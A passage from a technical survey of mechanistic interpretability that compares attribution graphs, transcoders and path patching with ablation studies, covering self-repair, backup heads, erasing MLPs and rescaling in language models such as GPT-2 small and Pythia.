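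Reversing a group is also a bigger change than removing it. Ameisen and colleagues often had to reverse groups because setting features to zero didn't change the output enough. They suspect that their interventions capture the real mechanisms only partly. Redundancy would also make the effect of setting a feature to zero small, since something else in the model could make up for the missing feature.

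In a broader test on 20 prompts, they set each feature to zero in turn. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first. This is good evidence that the graphs identify many real connections. But the interventions held MLP outputs fixed over a few layers, which limited compensation in those layers, and the test compared features, not heads.

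### What the graphs leave unexplained

Error terms have no inputs in the graph, so any path traced back to one ends there. Ameisen and colleagues measure how much of the influence on the output they can trace back to the input tokens. In a representative graph from a small 18-layer research model, for a prompt that ends "Examiner interviews are available via", they could trace 61%, and the other 39% came from error terms. When each layer had its own transcoder, the traceable share was 37%.

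Graphs also need pruning before anyone can read them, which typically removes nine out of ten nodes and about a fifth of the explained behaviour. On some prompts, very little is left to read. For a malware request written with scrambled capitals and spacing, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, and the graph could not show what had triggered the model's refusal.

Published accuracy figures vary widely because they measure different things, so they don't show how much better one transcoder is than another. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs in the 18-layer model without adding error terms, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of prompts. They had chosen prompts on which the model was correct but less than 80% confident. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports agreement on 98.7% of tokens for a model with 0.6 billion parameters,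 using its own set of prompts.

The influence scores also handle erasure poorly. They use the absolute value of each edge and scale the edges into each node to add up to 1. Suppose feature x adds 3 to a logit and also activates a second feature, which subtracts 3. Ignoring everything else, each feature has half the direct influence on the logit. All of the second feature's influence comes from x, so x has a total influence of 1, although removing it would not change the logit. Adding the paths with their signs would give the correct total of 0.

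Idle backups are missing from the graphs, because by default only active features have nodes. A reader therefore won't mistake an idle backup for a working component, but can't tell that the backup exists either. The graphs also don't show what keeps a feature inactive. For example, Ameisen and colleagues found "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that are suppressed when the model recognises a name. They discovered this by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". They suggest a more general search for features that are "one ablation away" from being active, a description that would fit backups well.

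### Why a head attended where it did

Freezing the attention weights leaves part of the mechanism out of the attribution graph. For example, if a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally" because a head attends to the word that followed "Aunt" earlier. The graph shows "Sally" passing from its earlier position to the output, but not why the head attended to that position.

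The same problem arises with multiple-choice questions. When Claude 3.5 Haiku chose answer B, 1945, for the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the choice to the letter B in the question but did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases in which this gap made their graphs "essentially useless".

The indirect object circuit would lose one of its main parts in the same way. The S-inhibition heads work by changing how much weight the name movers give to each name. Freezing those weights would remove this influence, and "Mary" would seem to reach the output only because it occurred earlier in the sentence.

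In response, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added explanations of attention to the graphs. An attention score is the product of two vectors, so if each vector is a sum of features, the score splits into one term for every pair of features. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features.

Other researchers have looked for simpler descriptions of what determines where a head attends. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, look for a small number of directions, or features, through which earlier components influence where a head attends. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) divides attention scores among such features in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. These methods explain much of why a head attends where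 it does, but they explain attention scores more directly than attention weights. The weights at all positions must add up to 1, so a head may attend strongly to "Mary" either because "Mary" has a high score or because every other position has a low one.

### When the replacement takes a shorter route

A transcoder can also predict an MLP's output correctly without computing it the same way. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLPs of an image generator with transcoders and got qualitatively the same images. This is a demanding test of the output, but it cannot show that the transcoders go through the same intermediate steps as the MLPs. That matters particularly for claims about production, because a chain of causes must consist of events that happened.

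Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives a simple case in which a transcoder's steps differ from those of the original network. The original network computes the absolute value of each input separately, using one neuron for positive values and one for negative values. Olah trained the transcoder on random inputs, with one input repeated so that it made up 5% of the data. The transcoder learned a feature that activated on the repeated input and produced the whole answer for it, although the original network processes that input like any other. Training favoured this shortcut because it activates one feature instead of three.

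Olah found that the special feature disappeared when training also penalised differences in how the two networks respond to small changes in the input. The remaining features were slightly distorted, and Olah presents the result as preliminary. The penalty also needs care in real models, where a single neuron may help represent several concepts, so matching the responses exactly would force the transcoder to copy irrelevant side effects.

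Cross-layer transcoders have a further way to take shortcuts, because a feature in an early layer can write directly to all the later ones. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this with a hand-built network that computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

The first layer computes the two XORs, and a single neuron in the second layer checks whether both are true. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the output of both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. Eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. In the original network, removing the second-layer neuron eliminates that answer. Separate transcoders for each layer, trained on the same data, recovered the two steps.

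The shortcut arises because the training objective penalises active features but adds little extra penalty when an already active feature also writes to later layers. If a feature writes vectors of equal size to N layers, the size that enters the penalty grows by a factor of √N. A feature that writes to four layers therefore counts as twice the size of one that writes to a single layer, while four separate single-layer features would together count as four times the size.

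Real models show signs of the same tendency. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while separate transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. The two kinds of transcoder also gave different accounts of how Gemma 2 2B continues the MIT software licence with the word "sell". Separate transcoders showed general features for lists of present-tense verbs, which also worked on an invented licence. In the cross-layer version, "sell" came almost directly from the words of the licence, as if the model had memorised it.

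No one can be sure which account is right without knowing the real mechanism in Gemma, and the researchers accept that the extra steps might be artefacts of the separate transcoders. One reader suggested that the cross-layer transcoder had missed a feature in this case. Another reader tried the obvious remedy, penalising each layer's output vector separately, on Qwen 3 models and saw little change in how active features were distributed across layers.

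Some readers also questioned whether a shortcut matters if it correctly predicts the model's behaviour on new inputs. It may not matter for many practical purposes, but it does to anyone who wants to know what produced an answer. Two programs can multiply numbers equally well, one by repeated addition and the other by long multiplication, but only one of them describes the steps a given machine performed.

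The shorter route also makes the graph much easier to read. Language models often strengthen the same information in one layer after another. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) explains that separate transcoders tend to rediscover the same feature in each layer, whereas a cross-layer transcoder can represent it once. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features collapsed into features in the first layer. But this merging removes the information needed to tell whether several MLPs were redundant. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that it can also hide real interactions, such as features for Copenhagen and Denmark that strengthen each other.

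### Path patching is a counterfactual test

Path patching follows signals through the original model, with no transcoder, but it does so by changing them. The experimenter runs the model on two texts and then repeats the first run, replacing the signal along certain connections with its value from the second. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the technique, which Wang and colleagues had introduced, to any set of paths. Take a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to the stream. Writing the input separately for every path gives

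output = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

In a normal run, all four x's are the same. To test whether the second layer uses the first layer's output, the experimenter changes only x₃. The signal is the difference between the two texts, and everything outside the chosen paths keeps its actual input. If the output changes, it depends on that path. This is the same kind of evidence an ablation gives, but for a connection instead of a whole component.

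The choice of path matters a lot when there is a backup. In the first section's example, suppose head A adds nothing on the second text. Replacing A's signal only on the way to the output gives the direct effect of −3, because head B still receives the original signal and stays inactive. Replacing it only on the way to B activates B and gives the indirect effect of +2.5. Path patching can therefore show that A is the active head and that its signal keeps B inactive, but the experimenter has to think to test the connection between them.

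Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used the method to test a standard account of how models continue repeated text. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", a model can predict "athan" because an early head has marked the first "athan" as following an "N". A later "induction head" attends to the marked position and copies the token there. The simplest version of this account involves only a few paths. In a small two-layer model without MLPs, the researchers replaced the signals on all other paths into two induction heads with signals from unrelated text, then measured how much of the model's performance remained. On their scale, 0% means the account does no better than assuming that the induction heads do not matter, and 100% means a perfect match with the original model on every example.

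| Input to the induction heads | Simplest paths | After a first revision |
|---|---|---|
| What to copy | 64.1% | 86.2% |
| What to look for | 48.7% | 72.6% |
| Marks at earlier positions | 53.5% | 55.8% |
| All three together | 28.2% | 48.6% |

The simplest account captured less than a third of the behaviour. Much of the improvement in later accounts came from adding paths through which first-layer heads pass information about the token at their own position. The induction heads can also read that token directly from the residual stream, so the same information reaches them by more than one route.

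Testing every connection this way takes many runs, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients, which measure how the output responds to very small changes. *FlyHack* (2026) compared two such estimates with the measured effects of changing each connection individually in a model of a fly's visual system. Both generally ranked important connections highly, but the sizes of the estimates were meaningful only for the kind of replacement they were designed for. When the replacement was an average value, the two methods left 127 and 72 of the truly important connections out of their own top 40s. About half of these were inhibitory, meaning they suppress activity.

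A gradient can misestimate the effect of removing a component that has a backup. Suppose A adds its own value to the logit difference, and its backup B adds max(0, 2.5 − A). When A is 3, reducing it slightly leaves B at zero, so the gradient doesn't reflect B's role as a backup. It therefore predicts that removing A will lower the score by 3, but the actual drop is 0.5. Integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient over all values of A from 0 to 3, gives the correct estimate of 0.5. But that estimate includes what B would add as A was removed, even though B added nothing on the actual run.

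## Experiments that compare removal with tracing on the same components

Splitting the final score into contributions from each component gives a component's direct effect, and ablating the component gives its total effect. When the two differ, something later in the model has responded to the ablation. Several groups have measured both effects on the same components to find out what responds and how.

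### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues compared removal with tracing for every attention layer and MLP layer of a language model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, built like DeepMind's Chinchilla. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which should continue with "baseball". The outcome was the logit of the model's top-ranked token, minus the average logit. They measured the direct effect by splitting this logit into each layer's contribution, and the total effect by resample ablation, averaged over 15 other prompts.

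They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because ablating a layer removes what it adds to the logit and also deprives later layers of a signal they may need. Instead, the direct effect was larger for most prompts and layers, and the two measures were only weakly correlated except in the late layers.

The expectation assumed that later layers can only do worse when a signal is missing. To check this, McGrath and colleagues computed every layer's direct effect twice, once on the intact run and once after ablating a single layer. In one example, when they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 added much more to the logit than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads in place of a severed one. They admit that the name is an exaggeration, since sometimes only one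 head grows in importance and the logit still falls on average.

The MLP layers responded differently. Many of them lower the logit of the top-ranked token on the intact run, and after the ablation they lowered it less. McGrath and colleagues' measure of compensation covers both responses:

compensation = Σ (direct effect of layer l after the ablation − direct effect of layer l on the intact run)

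The sum includes all later attention and MLP layers. It rises when a helpful layer contributes more or a harmful layer does less harm.

In the middle layers, the amount of compensation correlated closely with how much the ablated attention layer had contributed. The correlation was strongest at layer 23, where a straight line explained 92% of the variance across prompts. That percentage measures how predictable the compensation was, while the slope of the line measures how much of the loss later layers restored. The slope was below one for every layer past the 13th. In the middle layers, where the response was strongest, the model recovered about 70% of the lost logit.

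Attention layers accounted for much more of the response to early ablations than to late ones. By layer 22, the MLPs predicted the response better than the attention layers did. At layer 23, where compensation was most predictable, almost all of it came from MLPs erasing less, and hardly any came from one layer taking over another's function.

Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout caused the backup heads in GPT-2 small. But McGrath and colleagues found that a DeepMind model trained without dropout also compensates for missing layers, so dropout cannot be the general explanation. They have no firm alternative. No one removes layers in ordinary use, so the ability to cope without them looks like a waste of parameters. They speculate that training itself occasionally breaks a component, which would favour models that can manage without it.

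### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing a whole layer is a drastic change, and factual prompts are a narrow sample. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated single attention heads on ordinary text, in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. For the Pythia models and the two smaller GPT-2 models they typically used a million tokens from the Pile, the text collection behind Pythia's training. Each replacement for a head's output came from an unrelated passage. They define self-repair as

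self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, which is the total effect minus the direct effect in the terms of the first section. If the head had been helping and the self-repair is negative, later components did worse without it. Rushing and Nanda call this breakage.

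Any one head matters on only a small share of tokens, so the experiment used only the 2% of tokens where that head's direct effect was largest. On those tokens, ablating many of the heads in later layers led to self-repair, across model sizes and families. The repair was partial on average, since ablation still lowered the logit.

Self-repair was also very noisy. In Pythia-410M, the repair of a single head could be close to zero on one token and exceed the head's whole contribution on another, so that the model did better without the head. For some heads with sizeable direct effects, the direct effect on a token did not predict how much the logit would change when the head was removed. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have one clear explanation or to follow simple rules.

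They think searches for circuits can mostly tolerate this, because a few components matter far more than the rest and should still stand out even if ablation understates their importance. Components near the cut-off may be wrongly included or excluded.

### Repair by rescaling

Rushing and Nanda had expected later heads and MLPs to do nearly all the repairing. But they also found repair for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B, where attention and MLP run in parallel and no later layer can respond. That left the final normalisation. If S is the factor that divides the stream before the ablation and S′ the factor afterwards, then

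change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Removing a head whose output aligns with much of the stream shrinks the stream, so S/S′ exceeds 1. Suppose the logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.2 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. The 2% change in scale offsets almost two fifths of the head's direct effect.

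The results also depend on the type of ablation. For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, the ratio was above 1 on 91% of the selected tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zero ablation of another head in that layer sometimes raised the logit even though the head had been contributing positively to it.

It is uncertain how much self-repair comes from rescaling. In their summary, Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to it. However, they measured rescaling's contribution as a share of the head's direct effect, with each token's value capped between 0 and 100%. Without the caps, a few tokens with tiny direct effects made the averages meaningless. They present the 30% as a sign that the mechanism matters and warn against reading it as a precise estimate.

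### Erasing neurons and copy suppression

Rushing and Nanda count a later component as an eraser only if an earlier component's contribution causes it to cancel part of that contribution. In their example, an early component adds 1 to a logit, which causes a later one to subtract 0.7. Removing the early component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The self-repair is 0.7, even though no other component has replaced the early component's contribution.

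McGrath and colleagues had found erasure in whole MLP layers. Rushing and Nanda traced much of it to a few neurons. When they ablated a head in layer 30 of Llama-7B, the most responsive of the 11,008 neurons in the final MLP layer made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Which neurons responded most varied with the text. After one ablation in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of the tokens. Many other neurons also changed slightly, some in one direction and some in the other, so the strongest erasers do not account for the layer's whole response.

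Attention heads can erase as well. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) studies GPT-2 small's head 10.7, one of the two "negative name movers" in the indirect object circuit. When earlier layers favour a token that has already appeared in the text, this head attends to the earlier appearance and lowers the token's logit, which the paper calls copy suppression. After "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers favour a second "love", and suppressing it helps the model predict "war". When McDougall and colleagues deleted everything the head does except copy suppression, 76.9% of its influence on the model's predictions remained.

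Copy suppression explains why a head that lowers the right answer's score can contribute to self-repair. In the indirect object task, the name movers promote "Mary", which occurs earlier in the sentence, so the negative heads suppress it. When the name movers are ablated, the negative heads suppress "Mary" less. McDougall and colleagues measured how much each later head's contribution changed after the ablation and divided each change by the total. The two negative heads together accounted for 39% of the repair.

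The backup heads, by contrast, attend less to "Mary" while the name movers copy it, and they raise the score of a name when they attend to it. McDougall and colleagues could not fully explain what the backups respond to. When they removed the part of the name movers' signal that points towards "Mary", most backups behaved much as before, so some other part of the signal must be reducing their attention to the name.

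Rushing and Nanda suggest that a name mover's output marks the task as done. On this hypothesis, many heads can copy the name, the first to detect that it should be copied does so, and its output stops later heads from copying it too. In support, they fed the residual stream that the name movers receive directly to the backups, which then copied the name. They also found a head in GPT-2 Medium whose contribution shrank when they added its own output to its input. But they noticed no self-repair for induction heads, which continue repeated text, so the hypothesis can hardly apply to every kind of head.

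### The same gap from three different causes

Takeover, erasure and rescaling can all give the same pair of measurements. In the invented cases below, head A has a direct effect of 3 on the logit difference, but removing it lowers the score by only 1. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is from the intact run and the second is from the run without A. The rescaling is exaggerated to keep the numbers simple.

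| Case | Head A | Later component | Everything else | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A backup takes over | 3, 0 | 0, 2 | 4, 4 | 7, 6 |
| An eraser relents | 3, 0 | −2, 0 | 6, 6 | 7, 6 |
| The stream is rescaled | 3, 0 | none | 4, 6 | 7, 6 |

The first case is preemption, as with heads A and B in the first section. The total effect correctly measures how little the score depends on A, but it understates what A supplied.

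In the second case, nothing substitutes for A. On the intact run, A added 3 to the score directly and caused a loss of 2 through the eraser, so its net contribution was 1. The total effect describes this run better than the direct effect does, because the direct effect leaves out the loss that A caused.

Rescaling can occur without any other component changing its output. The repair comes from the division that follows all the components, so we cannot attribute it to any of them.

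Researchers can distinguish the three cases by measuring the direct effects before and after the ablation, or by repeating the ablation with the normalisation frozen. Neither the total effect alone nor the list of contributions on the intact run is enough to distinguish them.

### Freezing the backups

All these figures come from models available by early 2024. In 2026, several groups studied the question again with better controls and newer models.

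Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, revisited the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. Ablating the three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct effect of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they repeated the ablation with the backups frozen at their outputs from the intact model, the logit difference dropped by a further 0.57. The backups' response therefore accounts for part of the compensation.

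The backups' contribution had grown by 1.11, about twice the drop in the score when they could not respond. One possible reason for the difference is that other parts of the model made up for the frozen backups. Gong and colleagues call the backups dormant, but as a group they already contributed 0.57 before anyone removed anything.

Rescaling explains little of this. Gong and colleagues also measured how much more ablating a backup changed the output once the name movers were gone, and about 80% of this increase remained when they froze the normalisation. They then removed 16 other sets of three heads, chosen because removing them disturbed the model about as much as removing the name movers did. These removals did not single out the backups.

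They also tested eight models outside the GPT-2 family on repeated text. Their method ranks heads by how much more they matter once a chosen set is missing. Adding the top-ranked heads to an incomplete circuit worked better than adding random ones in all eight models, but better than adding the next-strongest induction heads, a tougher comparison, in only five. Across twelve tests on various mechanisms, the method's ranking agreed with directly measured repair in eleven, but the agreement was weak, averaging 0.12 where 1 would be perfect.

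Some circuits seem to have no backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports removing the circuit for animacy, the distinction between living and non-living things, from four models. A search through the remaining connections recovered almost none of the lost ability. The search might have missed a backup spread thinly over many connections, or one that appears only on other kinds of text.

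### Erasure on ordinary runs

Erasure seems to be common in newer models even when no one removes anything. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that different layers add to the stream, over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to add a vector that partly opposed the one added by the layer just before it. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' vectors was about −0.2, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. Layers further apart showed no such opposition.

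To check that a layer was responding to the one before it, Patrawala and colleagues scaled the earlier layer's output up and down before the next layer received it. Doubling the output made the next layer oppose it more strongly, and shrinking it weakened the opposition, in a nearly linear way. When they removed the output entirely, the next layer sometimes wrote in the missing direction, most clearly in early layers. They warn that such extreme changes take the model outside its normal range. The opposition was also selective, with the next layer fully reversing some directions and reinforcing others.

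MLPs do most of this correcting, which fits the earlier findings. But the two phenomena may overlap only partly, because this effect is strongest in the first two thirds of the layers, whereas McGrath and colleagues found their erasing MLPs late in the model. The measurements also cover the whole vector, while self-repair concerns only the part that changes the score. GPT-2 and the Phi models did not show the pattern at all, which is a reason to be cautious about generalising from GPT-2 small.

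### Is all self-repair a release of opposition?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, reject Rushing and Nanda's view that self-repair has no single explanation. They argue that the components that seem to compensate were already opposing the signal, and ablation only releases them.

Ahmad and colleagues asked four models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, whether statements were true or false. Each statement had a twin with the opposite answer. In each model, one or two "core" neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict. They moved the core's activation in steps instead of simply deleting it. On their scale, λ = 1 is the neuron's actual value, λ = −1 is its value on the twin, and λ = 0 is the midpoint, which favours neither answer. At each step they measured how much a later unit, such as a single neuron, contributed to the correct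 verdict.

The scale shows how imprecise an ordinary ablation can be. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false twin, so the midpoint is 4. The twin's value is one unit below the midpoint, but setting the neuron to zero moves it four units below, so λ = −4. An ablation meant to remove the signal has instead reversed it and made it four times as strong. The λ produced by zeroing also differs from one pair of statements to the next, which may explain some of the noise in earlier studies.

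Between λ = 1 and λ = −1, the later units' contributions roughly followed a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at two further doses fairly well, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. A unit that stayed inactive until the signal was gone would have produced a bend instead. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. Ahmad and colleagues call the 52 with a negative slope "counterweights" and the other 16 "relays". Many counterweights opposed the correct verdict on the intact run and supported it once the core's signal had been reversed far enough. An eraser that works in proportion to its input would do this, since opposing a reversed signal favours the original answer.

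These results are good evidence for erasure in this task, and for a response that grows gradually with the change in the signal. They do not show that takeover is an illusion, because a negative slope is compatible with several roles. Three invented units illustrate this:

| Unit | own | γ | Intact run (λ = 1) | Signal neutral (λ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eraser | 0 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Idle backup | 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
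| Working head that the core holds back | 3 | −1 | 2 | 3 |

All three would count as counterweights, but only the eraser worked against the answer. In the other two, the ablation removes the core's restraint on the unit. To tell them apart, we need the contribution on the intact run, which is own + γ.

In GPT-2 small, Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads their intervention could reach followed the linear rule, all with negative slopes. They conclude that the backup behaviour Wang and colleagues reported is the release of a coupling that was active all along. This may well describe the coupling correctly, but Gong and colleagues found that the backups as a group helped the right answer on the intact run, so the release of opposition to that answer cannot fully explain the backup behaviour.

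Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation that Ahmad and colleagues checked, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The two figures measure different things and come from different interventions. Removing a head that agrees with the stream tends to shrink the stream, while swapping a neuron's activation for its value on a similar statement doesn't necessarily do so. Ahmad and colleagues also studied only one task, and they chose their later units for having words related to truth or falsity in their output vectors. The ratio of counterweights to relays may be quite different for other tasks or for units chosen in other ways.

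### Which component is responsible?

McGrath and colleagues suggested that Halpern's work on actual causality might help settle whether the original component or the components that compensate for it are responsible for an output.

Tying the question to a particular run helps. If attention layer 20 contributes more only after an ablation, that extra contribution occurs on the ablated run and cannot have produced anything on the intact one. By Halpern's definition, layer 18 was a cause of the intact answer if removing it changes the answer while layer 20 is held at its value from the intact run. On the ablated run, layer 20's increased output is itself a candidate cause.

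The question is different at layer 23, where almost all the compensation came from MLPs that erased less. These MLPs did not replace the missing signal, so the ablated layer does not share credit with them. The remaining question is how much credit the layer deserves, given that the MLPs were cancelling part of its contribution. Rushing and Nanda similarly ask whether a head with a large direct effect whose removal changes nothing is irrelevant, or important but compensated for. The answer depends on whether a backup took over or an eraser had been cancelling the head's output.

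## Sorting redundant heads and MLP pathways by causal role

Preemption, overdetermination and erasure can all make removing a component look harmless, but they lead to different results in other experiments, so running several tests on the same component can usually narrow down its role. The example below uses an invented model to illustrate this.

### An example with a backup and an eraser

Head A adds 3.0 to the score of the right answer, measured as a logit difference. A later head, B, adds 0.2, a later MLP subtracts 0.8, and everything else adds 1.0. We hold the final normalisation fixed and suppose the model gives the right answer whenever the score exceeds 1.0.

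| Run | A | B | MLP | Everything else | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 3.0 | 0.2 | −0.8 | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| Without A | 0 | 1.9 | −0.3 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| Without A, all others frozen | 0 | 0.2 | −0.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Without A, only B frozen | 0 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Without B | 3.0 | 0 | −0.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Without A and B | 0 | 0 | −0.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Removing A lowers the score by only 0.8, and the model still gives the right answer. If every other component had kept its original output, the score would have fallen by 3.0, to 0.4, and the answer would have failed. The formula that Rushing and Nanda use for self-repair gives the size of the compensation:

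self-repair = change in score − change in A's direct effect = −0.8 − (−3.0) = 2.2

B provides 1.7 of this, because its contribution rises from 0.2 to 1.9. The MLP provides the other 0.5, because it now subtracts 0.3 instead of 0.8.

A is a preempting producer. It supplied most of the score on the intact run, and the answer survives without it only because B compensates. If B alone is frozen, the score drops to 0.9 and the answer fails. Freezing only the MLP would leave a score of 2.1, so the answer survives without the MLP's response.

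B is a backup, though it also contributes a little on the intact run. Removing it causes a drop of 0.2 when A is present and 1.9 when A is gone.

The MLP is only partly an eraser. It subtracts 0.5 in response to A and another 0.3 whether or not A is present. It doesn't respond to B, since it subtracts the same 0.3 whether B adds 1.9 or nothing.

A's label also depends on where we put the threshold. If the answer needed a score above 3.0, removing A alone would make it fail, because B's backup would be too weak. If the threshold were 0.3, the score would stay above it without A, even with everything else frozen, so A would only have increased the margin.

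### Why overdetermination needs a threshold or saturation

A and B do not overdetermine the answer, because B did very little on the intact run. In overdetermination, both heads would be at work and each would be enough without the other. This is harder to arrange with logits than with two rocks and a bottle, because contributions to a logit add up. Suppose two heads contribute c₁ and c₂, and everything else contributes r:

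score = r + c₁ + c₂

If nothing else responds, removing a head lowers the score by exactly what that head contributed. The score therefore depends on every head that adds to it, and none of them is redundant. Redundancy appears only if some later step ignores differences in the sum. If the model gives the right answer whenever the score exceeds t, the two heads overdetermine the answer when

r ≤ t, r + c₁ > t and r + c₂ > t

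With r = 0.5, c₁ = c₂ = 2 and t = 1, the score is 4.5 with both heads, 2.5 with one and 0.5 with neither. Removing each head lowers the score by 2, but the answer fails only when both are missing.

Saturation can hide a head's contribution even without a sharp threshold. Suppose there are only two candidate tokens, and two heads each add 3 to the logit difference between them. If nothing else contributes, the correct token has a probability of 99.8% with both heads, 95.3% with one and 50% with neither. Removing one head lowers the probability by less than five percentage points, and removing the other as well lowers it by about 45 more, even though each removal lowers the logit difference by the same amount.

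The same thing can happen inside the network. Mueller imagines two neurons that both push a later neuron towards the flat top of its response curve, so removing either one barely changes the later neuron's output. The two neurons might detect different things, such as geographical terms and political terms, while the later neuron predicts country names. GPT-2's activation function has no flat top but is nearly flat for strongly negative inputs, so overdetermination in its MLPs may more often involve two signals that each keep a neuron switched off.

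Mueller (2024) wrote that joint causes in neural networks usually add up, and that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) have since come close to demonstrating it in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. They classify a component's incoming connections by whether the component needs all of them (an AND gate), needs any one of them (an OR gate) or adds them up.

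To tell these apart, they search for important connections in two ways. One search starts from a normal run and replaces signals with their values on an altered text. It misses OR gates, because when either connection is replaced, the other is still enough. The other search starts from the altered text and restores normal signals. It finds OR gates but misses AND gates, because restoring only one of two necessary signals does nothing. Both searches find connections whose effects add together.

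Chen and colleagues then tested GPT-2 small on the indirect object task, removing one or two connections into the same component. For AND gates, removing one connection changed the output about as much as removing two. Where the connections' effects added up, removing two had a much larger effect than removing one. Removing a single connection into an OR gate had little effect.

These OR gates look more like overdetermination than preemption. Removing a connection from A to some later component leaves A's signal to everything else intact. If a backup stays idle because of A's signal, it would remain idle, and the removal should have a large effect. But Chen and colleagues measured the effect on the final output, and later components could have compensated. The check is also partly circular, because a connection enters the OR group only if the search from a normal run classified it as unimportant.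 The sorting can also misclassify additive connections as OR gates if one search keeps more connections than the other, so they had both searches keep the same number.

Even with this method, Chen and colleagues found that additive connections contributed much more to the output than AND and OR gates did. The search algorithm strongly affected how common each type appeared to be.

### Seven roles and five tests

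The table below extends the example's reasoning to seven roles. A sole producer supplies the signal and has no substitute. Constant background support is a signal that is necessary for the answer but nearly the same across similar inputs. The "primary" is the component that supplied most of the signal on the actual run. For an overdetermining producer, "primary" means the other producer, and for a switch, it means the route that was on.

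| Role | Contribution on the actual run | Removal alone | Removal with later components frozen | Removal after the primary is gone | Content from another input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sole producer | large | answer fails | answer fails | is the primary | answer follows the new content |
| Overdetermining producer | large | answer survives* | answer survives | answer fails | the two producers conflict |
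| Preempting producer | large* | answer survives* | answer fails* | is the primary | answer follows the new content if the backup stays idle |
| Idle backup | near zero* | no change | no change | answer fails* | no change |
| Double preventer | near zero* | answer fails if there is a threat* | no change | score still falls if the threat remains | answer fails if the new signal does not stop the threat* |
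| Switch | near zero | answer survives by the other route | no change | answer returns | answer survives |
| Constant background support | steady across inputs | zeroing lowers the score* | score falls only if the support is direct | similar fall | no change* |

No single study has tested all of these predictions, so the table combines several sources. Asterisks mark the cells where experiments on language models have shown at least a partial version of the result. For example, experiments on backup heads show that the score falls further when the primary heads are already missing, but they don't show the answer failing outright. The evidence for overdetermination comes from Chen and colleagues, who removed single connections. The other cells follow from the definitions and from small models like the one above.

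Preemption and overdetermination differ most clearly in the column for freezing. In preemption, a frozen backup cannot respond, so the answer loses its support, whereas in overdetermination the second producer was already supplying enough for the answer to survive. If a component works only through later ones, the experimenter has to freeze selectively, because freezing everything would make that component appear to do nothing, whatever its role.

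The switch hypothesis makes the most unusual prediction. Removing the active head should leave neither head writing the answer, but removing the switching signal as well should activate the other head and restore the answer. This recovery would be good evidence for a switch, but none of the heads discussed here has passed this test.

Replacing a component's signal with one from another input shows what the signal represents. It can also change an overdetermined answer that survives the component's removal. If two heads each add 2 in favor of "Mary" over "John", removing one leaves the other's 2, but making one write "John" with the same strength cancels the other's contribution.

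### Name movers and their backups

The three name movers in GPT-2 small come closest to being preempting producers, since Wang and colleagues found that they had large direct effects but that removing them barely lowered the score. McDougall and colleagues' calculation from the heads' weights also supports this, because it shows that the name movers suppress the backups' attention.

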